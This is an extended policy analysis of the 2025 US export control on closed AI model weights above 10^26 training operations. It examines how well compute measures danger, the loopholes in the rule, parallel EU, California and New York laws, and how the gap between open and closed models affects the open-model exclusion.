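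- **Do open models stay behind closed ones?** A long delay makes closed weights worth guarding and gives officials time to learn about a danger before anyone publishes it. With a short delay, a licence for closed weights achieves little unless governments also control publication, including in China.
- **Does withholding weights limit misuse?** If attackers need the weights to get past safeguards, both closed and published weights deserve more protection. If they can get most of what they want through an API, or lack laboratory skills that no model can supply, a licence for weights protects people less than its supporters hope.

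## Whether training operations measure dangerous capability

The Bureau of Industry and Security called the number of training operations a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance, but did not claim that it measured danger directly. The 10^26 threshold therefore assumed that more operations make a better model and that a better model gives more help to someone planning an attack. Both assumptions are true as rough generalisations, but the licence requirement applies to individual models. The assumptions are much less reliable at that level because different companies make models in different years by different methods.

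### What scaling research supports

BIS relied on researchers' general agreement that, for a fixed architecture, more operations improve performance. It acknowledged that they disagreed about whether to use extra operations on a larger model or on more data.

Research on "scaling laws" supports this. A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text, and researchers call its average error the loss. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI found that if a developer chooses the model's size well, the loss is roughly proportional to C^−0.05, where C is the number of training operations. Ten times as many operations therefore reduce the loss by about 11%. The pattern held over such a wide range that developers could use small models to forecast the loss of large ones. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) says this predictability makes operations a reasonable proxy for capability.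 It adds that regulators can count and detect computing power, and that only a few companies make the chips.

However, the loss is an average over all kinds of text, so an 11% reduction could come from better grammar, better chemistry or small improvements in everything. Nobody can tell from the loss alone whether a model can now explain why a novice's experiment failed.

Even with similar architectures, two models can use about the same number of training operations and differ in quality. In 2022, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had four times as many weights but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Developers also change the architecture, choose better data and improve the training procedure. BIS needed to compare models that differed in all these ways, but the consensus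 it cited was limited to a "fixed architecture" and does not cover such comparisons.

### How BIS counted operations

BIS explained its method with a simple model, a single layer that connects every input to every output. With I inputs and O outputs, the layer has N = I × O weights. To process one data point, a step called the forward pass, the computer multiplies each weight by an input and adds the result to a running total. This takes two operations per weight, or 2N in total.

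The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, takes twice as many operations. The computer has to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, and also how much of the error to pass back to whatever came before the layer. Each calculation takes another 2N operations. The total for one data point is therefore 2N + 4N = 6N, and for D data points it is

training operations ≈ 6 × N × D.

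A layer with three inputs and two outputs has six weights, so each data point takes 12 operations in the forward pass and 24 in the backward pass. Training the layer on a thousand data points takes 36,000 operations.

In a language model, the data points are tokens. The formula is only an approximation for a real model, because it omits some steps, such as the comparisons a model makes between the tokens of a text. BIS told developers to count all the relevant operations. Here is the calculation for two open-weight models that existed when BIS published the 2025 rule:

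| Model | Weights used per token (N) | Training tokens (D) | 6 × N × D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, July 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek, December 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights in total, but its architecture, called a mixture of experts, passes each token through only some parts of the model. Idle weights perform no operations, so N is the number of active weights. Using all 671 billion would give 6.0 × 10^25 operations, eighteen times too many, and would wrongly suggest that DeepSeek had used more operations than Meta.

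DeepSeek reported that its model matched or beat Llama 3.1 405B on most of the tests it ran, with less than a tenth of the training operations. The comparison probably exaggerates how fast methods were improving, because Meta had deliberately chosen a simpler architecture that uses every weight for every token. It is still a serious problem for ranking models by operations, because a regulator who ranked these two by 6ND would have expected Llama to be far ahead.

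### Counting the teacher's training

A developer could try to stay below the threshold through distillation. It would train a large "teacher" model, keep it in the United States, and train a smaller "student" on the teacher's outputs. The student could gain much of the teacher's ability with few training operations of its own, and the developer could then export the student's weights.

BIS anticipated this in Technical Note 3 to entry 4E091. If more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by a single other model, the developer had to add the operations spent generating that data to the model's total. If the other model's weights were unpublished, the developer also had to add the operations spent training it.

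| Student's own training | Share on the teacher's data | Teacher | Total under Note 3 | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 12% | Unpublished, 2 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^26, plus generation | Yes |
| 10^25 | 9% | Unpublished, 2 × 10^26 | 10^25 | No |
| 10^25 | 12% | Published, 2 × 10^26 | 10^25, plus generation | No |
| 10^25 | 12% | Unpublished, 5 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25, plus generation | No |

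Counting the operations used to generate the data rarely changes whether a student model exceeds the threshold. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, which uses 2N operations, where N is the number of active weights. A teacher with 400 billion active weights could generate a trillion tokens with 8 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of the threshold. The student in the first row exceeds the threshold because the teacher's own training is counted.

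The BIS note treated different versions of a teacher as one model, so a developer could not split the data among near-identical copies. It also prevented double counting. If model A helped train B and C, and both helped train D, the developer added A's operations to D's total only once.

The note is less clear about a student with several distinct teachers. Suppose two unpublished models each supply 8% of the training. The opening sentence does not apply, because it concerns a single model and neither passes 10% alone. Under a later sentence, the developer should count only the training of the largest model if multiple unpublished models generated the data for more than 10% of the operations. That sentence covers the student if it is read on its own, but not if it is read as a limit on the opening sentence.

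A bigger weakness is that effective distillation may need far less than 10% of a student's training. In January 2025, DeepSeek trained several small open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced by its reasoning model R1, and greatly improved their mathematics and programming. Even at 10,000 tokens each, the examples would total 8 billion tokens. Alibaba had already trained some of those small models on 18 trillion tokens, more than two thousand times as many. DeepSeek had published R1's weights, so Note 3 would not have counted R1's training anyway. But a developer whose teacher model had unpublished weights could have used the same method and stayed far below 10%.

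Because the note covered only unpublished data, a developer could apparently also have avoided it entirely by posting the teacher's outputs online before using them. But that would have given the data to its competitors, which is probably enough to deter most companies.

### The debate over compute thresholds

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the best-known case for such thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They defended using the count of training operations as an initial filter because it correlates with capability and is easier for regulators to quantify than the other things that go into a model. Some mistakes are acceptable at this stage, since the closer examination that follows should clear a harmless model.

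Heim and Koessler also discussed alternatives, including capability tests, risk estimates and "effective compute", which adjusts the operation count for better training methods. If a developer's methods were three times as efficient as an agreed reference, 4 × 10^25 operations would count as 1.2 × 10^26. That would deal with a case like DeepSeek-V3, but officials would need to know how efficient each developer's methods were, and developers keep their best ones secret.

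Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, published the best-known criticism the same year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes her as calling the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". She concluded that fixed thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

The two positions are closer than they sound, because Heim and Koessler accepted that the count was an imperfect measure of risk, and Hooker's criticism is strongest against a law that relies on the count alone. BIS came close to writing such a rule. It excluded closed models that were no better than the best open one, but any other closed model above 10^26 needed a licence, whatever its test results. BIS also promised to consider better measures of capability "as they become available", which suggests it regarded the number as provisional.

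### How well the proxy predicts performance

Epoch AI in effect tested BIS's claim while estimating the training operations of models whose developers keep the number secret. It took models with known training operations and fitted a curve relating those operations to scores on each of several common tests. It then used the curves to infer a model's operations from its scores. To check the method, it hid the true figure for each known model in turn and tried to recover it.

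Epoch's estimates of training operations were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0. Epoch inferred 2.6 × 10^25 operations for Llama 3.1 405B, when the true figure was 3.8 × 10^25. It inferred 4.6 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-V2, the predecessor of DeepSeek-V3, when the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24, because the model performed like one trained with more than four times as many operations.

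This supports BIS's position, since operations and general performance are related closely enough for Epoch to estimate one from the other, usually to the right order of magnitude. But an error of a factor of 2.2 in either direction around 10^26 gives a range of 4.5 × 10^25 to 2.2 × 10^26, which includes many of the models a licensing officer would have to judge. Epoch also achieved this accuracy only by leaving out less efficient models when it fitted the curves. It did not use the method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because their performance may relate differently to their training.

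Two models from February 2025 show that the threshold could be a poor guide to how a particular pair of models compared in capability. Epoch estimates that xAI trained Grok-3 with 4.6 × 10^26 operations and that Anthropic trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet with about 3.4 × 10^25, less than a thirteenth as many. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, the best scores the companies reported were 84.6% for Grok-3 and 84.8% for Claude. Both companies got those scores by letting the model make many attempts at each question, and one test is not enough to determine which model is better. But 4E091 would have covered Grok-3 and probably not Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even though Claude's weights would have been about as useful for answering chemistry questions.

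### Better methods and reinforcement learning

As training methods improve, the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year. Epoch's researchers estimated in 2024 that the number of operations needed to train a language model to a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 operations in January 2025 would take about 1.3 × 10^25 two years later. A developer could then build a model with the abilities that had worried BIS while staying far below the threshold.

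Since late 2024, developers have also made heavy use of reinforcement learning after pre-training, the first and longest phase of training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Developers use it to produce reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives pre-training operations as an example of "how a proxy can go wrong", because reinforcement learning and the computing power used to run a model have both become relatively more important.

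Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, allows a rough comparison between training operations and capability. The operations used to train frontier language models have grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The best score on Epoch's capability index, which combines many tests, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Such a large difference would be surprising if training operations were the main cause of progress. The index may overstate the change in some dangerous capabilities, since reasoning models have improved most at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

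More pre-training has sometimes produced disappointing models. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, took 1.7 times as many training operations as GPT-4o, but it let many observers down, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. The article still argues that the race to scale up pre-training is not over.

BIS counted reinforcement learning, since its total included all training after pre-training, but it did not settle how to count the attempts a model makes at problems during that training. Suppose a model with 100 billion active weights makes 64 attempts at each of a million problems, at 10,000 tokens an attempt. Writing those 640 billion tokens takes two operations per active weight per token, or 1.3 × 10^23 operations. Training the model on the best eighth of the attempts (80 billion tokens) takes six operations per active weight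 per token, or 4.8 × 10^22. Writing the attempts therefore accounts for nearly three-quarters of the operations.

BIS told developers to count every step of training but not the collection and curation of data, and a model's attempts during reinforcement learning could fall under either. Technical Note 3 would probably have required developers to count the attempts if they supplied more than 10% of the training, because it treated earlier versions of a model as a data-generating model. Below that level, it is unclear whether they counted. The totals in this example are small next to 10^26, so the ambiguity would have affected few models in January 2025, but it would have mattered more as developers used more reinforcement learning.

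Epoch does not estimate the training operations for OpenAI's o3, a leading reasoning model of 2025, but thinks OpenAI probably built it on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o, which Epoch estimates took 3.8 × 10^25 operations. If the base model took about that many, OpenAI would have had to use another 6.2 × 10^25 in later training, more than for the base model, before o3 reached the threshold of 10^26.

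Reinforcement learning is also easier to hide than pre-training. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* notes that it requires machines to exchange weight updates less often. A developer can therefore spread the work over several sites, and an outsider looking for one enormous cluster of chips may miss it.

### Computation spent on answering

BIS counted only the operations used in training. A user can often get better results from a finished model by using more computation to run it, which engineers call inference. For example, the user can let the model write out longer reasoning, let it look up documents, or have it make many attempts and keep the best one.

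The effect of repeated attempts can be large. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%.

In practice, a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so its attempts are not fully independent and the gain is smaller. The user must also be able to recognise a correct answer. Someone trying to break into a computer can quickly see whether an attack works, but someone trying to grow a pathogen may need weeks in a laboratory to test each suggestion. Extra computation at inference therefore probably increases the danger of cyberattacks more than that of biological weapons, at least when it is used for repeated guessing. Using it for a longer chain of reasoning could increase both dangers.

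Inference for a single user takes far fewer operations than training. A model with 37 billion active weights, like DeepSeek-V3, uses about 7.4 × 10^10 operations to generate a token. A 50,000-token chain of reasoning therefore takes 3.7 × 10^15 operations, and a thousand such chains take 3.7 × 10^18. That is about a millionth of what DeepSeek used to train the model, so adding one user's inference would hardly change the training total. Inference becomes large only when added up across all users. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* cites a report that inference took about four times as much computing power as training, and recommends including inference in any measure of performance.

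That advice is hard to follow in an export control. When a developer applies for a licence, neither it nor BIS knows how much computing power the recipient, or a later thief, will use to run the model. BIS could reasonably have left inference to its chip controls, which limit what a recipient can run. A better way to allow for inference in a weight control would be to test each model with long chains of reasoning and many attempts, and to base the licensing decision on the results.

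No other government has solved this problem either. *Beyond Training*, a survey published in September 2026, found that every existing computing-power threshold applies to training and that none imposes any duty on inference. It describes the thresholds as still useful for finding powerful models at the training stage, but recommends separate rules for what happens afterwards. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that companies' capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for total computing capacity.

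### From performance to danger

Even a perfect measure of general performance would not fully capture danger. How well a model answers questions about pathogens depends partly on whether its developer included papers about them in the training data. Two models trained with the same number of operations and with equal average scores could therefore differ greatly in how much they would help someone develop a weapon.

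Specialised models, such as the chemical or biological one in BIS's main example, are the clearest case. Epoch searched for biological models trained with more than 10^25 operations and found none publicly disclosed, so every publicly known biological model was trained with at most a tenth of the operations at the licensing threshold.

The link is stronger for general models, because planning, programming and reading scientific papers are useful for both harmful and harmless work. A developer that trains a much larger general model should expect it to improve at some dangerous tasks, even if nobody can predict which ones.

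### How many models have passed 10^26

The first model above the threshold in Epoch's records is xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, a month after BIS published the rule. Epoch's table, whose latest entries date from mid-2025, lists 33 models at or above 10^25 operations. Only two have estimates above 10^26: Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch calls the Opus 4 figure "speculative" and gives a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, which includes the threshold. It gives no figure for several other leading models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

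Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecast about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The institute combined trends in spending, chip prices and the length of training runs with how developers had divided their operations among large and small models in the past. Its forecasts for 2027 ranged from about 10 models in a cautious scenario to about 80 in an aggressive one.

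These figures understate how many sets of weights 4E091 would have covered. Epoch counts each training run once, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1, which DeepSeek built from V3, are a single model in its forecast. 4E091 would have controlled every unpublished version of a model above the threshold, including versions a company had adapted for particular customers.

Outsiders have found it harder to track the size of training runs since 2025. In a 2026 summary of its findings, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. If the largest runs had kept growing fivefold a year, they would have passed 4 × 10^27 by November 2026. Either growth has slowed or, more probably, developers have trained larger models without disclosing the numbers. Developers have the hardware for larger runs. Epoch estimates that the largest known data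 centre, in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. At 40% of their peak speed, that many chips would perform 10^26 operations in about 47 hours.

Even specialists have misjudged how close AI models are to the 10^26 threshold. Epoch estimates that Grok-3 met it, and GPT-4 was already within a factor of five in 2023. Yet Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* states that no current model meets the threshold and that it is several orders of magnitude above the current generation.

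A developer knows its own total training operations, so this confusion would not have prevented an honest company from complying with 4E091, but it would have made a dishonest one harder to catch. BIS could have estimated a company's operations from its chips and the length of a training run, but an estimate close to 10^26 would rarely have been precise enough to prove a violation.

### What other laws add to the count

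Legislators have kept using training operations despite these problems. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains that any threshold is a compromise, because risk usually rises continuously but a law needs a definite line based on something officials can measure.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer can try to rebut the presumption. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold based on other evidence, such as its abilities and number of users. The developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects that 165 models will exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028.

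California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, adopted the threshold of 10^26 training operations and added a revenue test. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that most of the duties fall on developers that, with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year. Those companies must publish a plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. A smaller company that crosses 10^26 needs to publish only a high-level report on each model, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and can advise the legislature to change them. In the law's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, the legislature acknowledged that models behind the frontier might also pose catastrophic risks in future.

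New York reached a similar position later. The legislature's original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, and a separate clause covered models distilled from them, according to the bill published by the New York State Senate. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

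The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* drops the cost test and the distillation clause, and adopts California's revenue test. It counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, as BIS did, but its definition does not mention a teacher's training. A company could therefore distil a model above 10^26 operations into a much smaller one that falls outside New York's definition, even if all the student's data came from the teacher, whereas BIS would have counted the teacher's training.

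| Law | Training operations | What it adds to the count | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | Developers can rebut the presumption; the Commission can designate smaller models | Evaluate the model, reduce risks, report incidents |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million in revenue; yearly review | Publish safety plans and reports |
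| New York's amended RAISE Act | More than 10^26, including later training | Heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish safety plans and reports; report incidents within 72 hours |
| 4E091 | 10^26 or more, including later training and sometimes a teacher's | Exclusions for published models and for closed models no better than them | Obtain a licence to export the weights |

The revenue test spares small companies from rules they might struggle to meet, but it has little to do with how dangerous a model is. It would make no sense in an export control, because a company's revenue doesn't affect how much a thief gains from its weights. The European approach is more useful to BIS because the Commission can include a dangerous model below the compute threshold or exempt a harmless one above it.

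An American start-up with $50 million in revenue might train a closed model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, test it thoroughly and find that it gives no useful help with weapons. In California the company would publish a short report on the model. In Europe it could present its test results and argue that the model posed no systemic risk. Under 4E091, it would have needed a licence to send the weights to an Indian customer unless an equally good open model existed. Regulators would have reviewed the application under a presumption of denial.

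## How the threshold was meant to move, and where open models would have put it

The Bureau of Industry and Security presented the threshold of 10^26 training operations as provisional. It wrote in its press release that the controls would "initially" apply to closed weights above that level, and in the preamble it promised to consider better measures of capability. It left open weights uncontrolled "for now", but set no date for revisiting any of these choices.

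The open-model exclusion was the only part of the control that could move the threshold without a new regulation. It was meant to exempt closed models once open ones had caught up with them. Open models came close to the best closed ones in 2025 and 2026, but the exclusion would probably not have moved the threshold. BIS defined the exclusion by the number of operations needed to match the best open model, and that number was probably still below 10^26 in December 2026.

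### A yearly review for chips but not for weights

BIS set a schedule of chip allowances through 2027 and promised to review later allowances every year with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense, because national security needs, geopolitics and the industry were all changing. Those reasons apply at least as well to model weights, but BIS published no schedule for the 10^26 threshold and did not promise to review it.

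The Bureau of Industry and Security could have changed the threshold quickly with another interim final rule. It had issued or revised controls on advanced chips and data centres five times between October 2022 and December 2024, and it was taking comments on the 2025 rule until 15 May 2025.

A review date is useful even to an agency that can act at any time, because officials then have to justify leaving a number unchanged. Without a date, the threshold would have stayed at 10^26 until someone in BIS found the time and political support to change it.

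The exclusion could only raise the threshold, so it could not replace a review. If better training methods had let a developer build a dangerous model with 6 × 10^25 operations, 4E091 would not have controlled it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5, a leading closed model when it came out in August 2025, was trained with 6.6 × 10^25 operations, though it calls the figure speculative. If that is right, OpenAI could have sent GPT-5's weights to a company in India without a licence under 4E091.

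### How the open-model exclusion worked

BIS put the exclusion in Note 2 to entry 4E091. Applying it takes four steps:

1. Find the most capable model whose weights anyone has published, judged by "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks".
2. Work out how many training operations a developer would need to match that model with the most efficient published methods.
3. Free every closed model trained with fewer operations than that.
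4. Never lower the number because training methods have improved.

If M is the highest number that step 2 has produced so far, a closed model needs a licence only if its training operations reach

the larger of 10^26 and M.

The last step gives developers certainty. Without it, a company could legally send a model abroad and then need a licence for the same model a year later, only because someone had published a way to train an equally capable model with less compute. The table shows how the threshold would move over four years, using invented figures.

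| Year | What happens | Operations needed to match the best open model | M | Effective line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A developer publishes model A | 4 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
| 2 | A developer publishes the stronger model B | 1.5 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| 3 | Researchers publish a better training method | 8 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| 4 | A developer publishes the still stronger model C | 3 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 |

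The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes this as letting the scale "float upwards" with published models. It summarises the test as the number of operations needed to train the most advanced published model, but omits the condition that the count be based on the most efficient published methods. If an open developer had wasted half its computing power, that half would not have raised the threshold.

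Note 2 does not restrict who publishes the open model. A Chinese company could therefore have raised the American threshold by posting a strong enough model online, and American developers could then have exported, without a licence, closed models that had previously needed one. This follows from BIS's reasoning, since a thief gains nothing from secret weights if better ones are freely available. But BIS would have let the threshold depend partly on companies it was trying to keep American weights away from.

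### Who would have judged the best open model

In the preamble, BIS assigned the comparison between open and closed models to the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. The control text is less definite. It let an exporter classify its own model using guidance from BIS or technical opinions from the two agencies, "should such opinions have been published". Otherwise, the exporter could ask BIS to classify it.

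It is unclear whether any guidance or opinion appeared. The agencies had only four months from the rule's publication until the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. In June 2025 the department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

A developer would have had trouble applying the exclusion without guidance. It knows how many operations it used to train its own model, but step 2 requires an estimate of how many someone else would need to train a different one. BIS did not name the benchmarks or explain how to weight them. Even Epoch's estimates from benchmark scores were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, enough to change the result in most cases near the threshold.

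CAISI later published comparisons that could have supported such an opinion. In November 2025, it found that Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release but behind the leading American ones. That would have helped with step 1, but someone would still have had to convert the result into a number of operations.

### When a weaker closed model stays controlled

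The preamble and press release describe an exclusion that compares models' capabilities, but the binding control text compares their training operations. In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it would exempt closed models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model". It repeated this in the press release and added that such models would be exempt "even if they exceed the 10^26 threshold".

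The two tests give the same answer only if the closed developer trains about as efficiently as the best published methods allow. DeepSeek-V3 shows why they could differ. It roughly matched Llama 3.1 405B with only 3.3 × 10^24 operations, and DeepSeek published a detailed account of how. M was therefore probably only about a thirtieth of 10^26 when BIS issued the rule, so an open model could have become much better than DeepSeek-V3 without moving the threshold.

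Epoch's comparison of open and closed models in May 2026 contains a possible example. It scores them on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

| Model | Weights | Released | Training operations | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | Open | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142.2 |
| Grok 4 | Closed | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150.0 |
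| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher than xAI's Grok 4, although xAI had apparently used 86 times as many training operations. Under the preamble's test, Grok 4 would have become exempt from the license requirement in January 2026. Under the control text, it would have remained covered, because a developer could evidently match K2.5 with about 6 × 10^24 operations and the threshold would have stayed at 10^26.

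The example is not conclusive because Epoch's confidence intervals overlap. They run from 145.1 to 154.6 for K2.5 and from 144.4 to 154.3 for Grok 4, so the two models may be equally good or Grok 4 may be better. But open models kept improving, and Moonshot's next one, Kimi K2.6, scored 151.6 in April 2026. An open model almost certainly overtook Grok 4 at some point in 2026, and the control text would still have required a licence for Grok 4's weights.

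The opposite mistake could occur once M had risen above 10^26. Suppose M stood at 3 × 10^26 and an American developer used better private methods to train a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations. The model might be far stronger than any open one, yet the control would not cover it. BIS had reason to expect such cases because it believed that closed developers had private methods of this kind.

BIS may have preferred operations because a developer can count them. That is a good reason to use 10^26 operations as the basic threshold, but a poor reason to use operations in the exclusion. Officials would have had to compare benchmark scores anyway to find the best open model. They could have compared the closed model's score directly with the open model's, which would have avoided the hardest step and achieved what BIS said it wanted.

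### The gap between open and closed models

If BIS had applied the preamble's test, the gap between open and closed models would have determined how long each closed model stayed under control. Several groups have measured this gap since January 2025, and their estimates for general ability range from about two to eight months.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first had an equal or higher score to when each open model's weights came out. The scores are from the Progress Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. DeepSeek's first major reasoning model, R1, was 130 days behind when it was published on 20 January 2025, five days after the 2025 rule appeared in the Federal Register. Kimi K3, from July 2026, was 95 days behind, and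 Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November.

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models lagged by an average of about three months, or 7 ECI points. By May 2026, the average since January was four months and 8 points, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes as a slight widening. Around the same time, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) scored the two best open models at 54 on its Intelligence Index, against 60 for the leading closed model, GPT-5.5.

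CAISI found a longer gap in April 2026, when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the frontier.

| Measured by | Date | Open model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days at release |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Average of the best | 3 months; 7 ECI points |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Artificial Analysis | April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 and MiMo V2.5 Pro | 6 points (54 against 60) |
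| Epoch AI | January–May 2026 | Average of the best | 4 months; 8 ECI points |
| Raschka | July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 95 days at release |
| Raschka | November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days; 31 points (337 against 368) |

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of model. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, which Artificial Analysis scored two points below the best open models of that month. CAISI also used its own suite of benchmarks, and a model's performance can vary between suites.

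Timing explains more of it. An open model's lag is lowest on release day, then grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights on 27 July, 100 days before it published K3.1 Pro's. If no better open model had come out in between, the lag would have grown from 95 to 195 days before dropping to 64, averaging about 145 days over the period. Other companies did release strong open models in those months, so the true average was probably lower. Still, a lag of two or three months on release day is consistent with Epoch's average of four. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) also observes that the gap "resets every release cycle", and estimates it at 4.4 months based on how long a task a model can complete.

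The evidence is less clear on whether the gap has narrowed. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies one version of the Intelligence Index to models of all dates. On that measure, the lag shrank from 9.8 months for DeepSeek-V3 to between 2 and 3.5 months by June 2026. But the index uses tests that are hard for current models, so older models all score low and their order is unreliable. Raschka's figures show less of a trend. Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind in July 2024, before R1, while Amazon's open model Ergo was 175 days behind on 1 December 2026. Together, these figures suggest that the best open models stayed a few months behind throughout, with Moonshot's last two releases closer than most.

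Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, and that Kimi K3 was a sign this lead had collapsed faster than they expected.

All these measurements compare models that the public can use. Closed-model developers often have stronger models in testing, and thieves could steal those too. The gap between the best open weights and the best closed weights a thief could steal is therefore probably longer than any figure in the table.

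### A longer gap in hacking

BIS chose an aggregate of general benchmarks to identify the best open model, but it was worried about particular abilities. Open models trail closed ones by longer in hacking than in general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the hacking gap at six to seven months in October 2026, when Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open model on Epoch's hacking index. Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated it at four to seven months in August, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

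The two comparisons can give very different results. Kimi K3 came third overall on Artificial Analysis's general index, but the British and American institutes' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the newest closed models at hacking. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that it scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%.

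Moonshot then deliberately widened the difference. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how the company measured its next model's ability to write working exploits and reduced it before publishing the weights. K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the Progress Index, so under the preamble's test, its publication would have lifted the license requirement for Fable 5.1 and every weaker model. A hacker could still have had good reason to steal one of those closed models, because Moonshot had reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits.

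BIS's argument that nobody would bother to divert a weaker closed model therefore holds only if "weaker" means weaker at the dangerous task. A safer exclusion would have required the open model to match the closed one on general benchmarks and on tests of hacking and of biological and chemical weapons capabilities. CAISI was already running some of those tests.

### DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro as tests of the exemption

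BIS had exempted open weights from licensing partly because no open model was known to have reached 10^26 operations and the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. The most serious challenge to those reasons was DeepSeek-R1 at the start of the period and Kimi K3.1 Pro at the end.

Both of BIS's statements remained true after DeepSeek released R1, although the release came so soon after the rule that it looked like an immediate refutation. R1 reached the level of a closed model, OpenAI's o1-preview, that had come out 130 days earlier, on 12 September 2024, as the company's first reasoning model. Epoch estimates that even R1's updated version took only 4.0 × 10^24 operations, a twenty-fifth of the threshold.

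R1 cast doubt on BIS's view that less computing power and a lack of private methods held open developers back. DeepSeek had much less computing power and still caught up quickly with a new method. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* attributes R1's success to DeepSeek's extremely quick switch to reasoning models, and K3's to steady work on data, algorithms and other known ingredients. If that is right, K3 is stronger evidence that open developers can stay close, since a laboratory cannot count on being early to every new idea.

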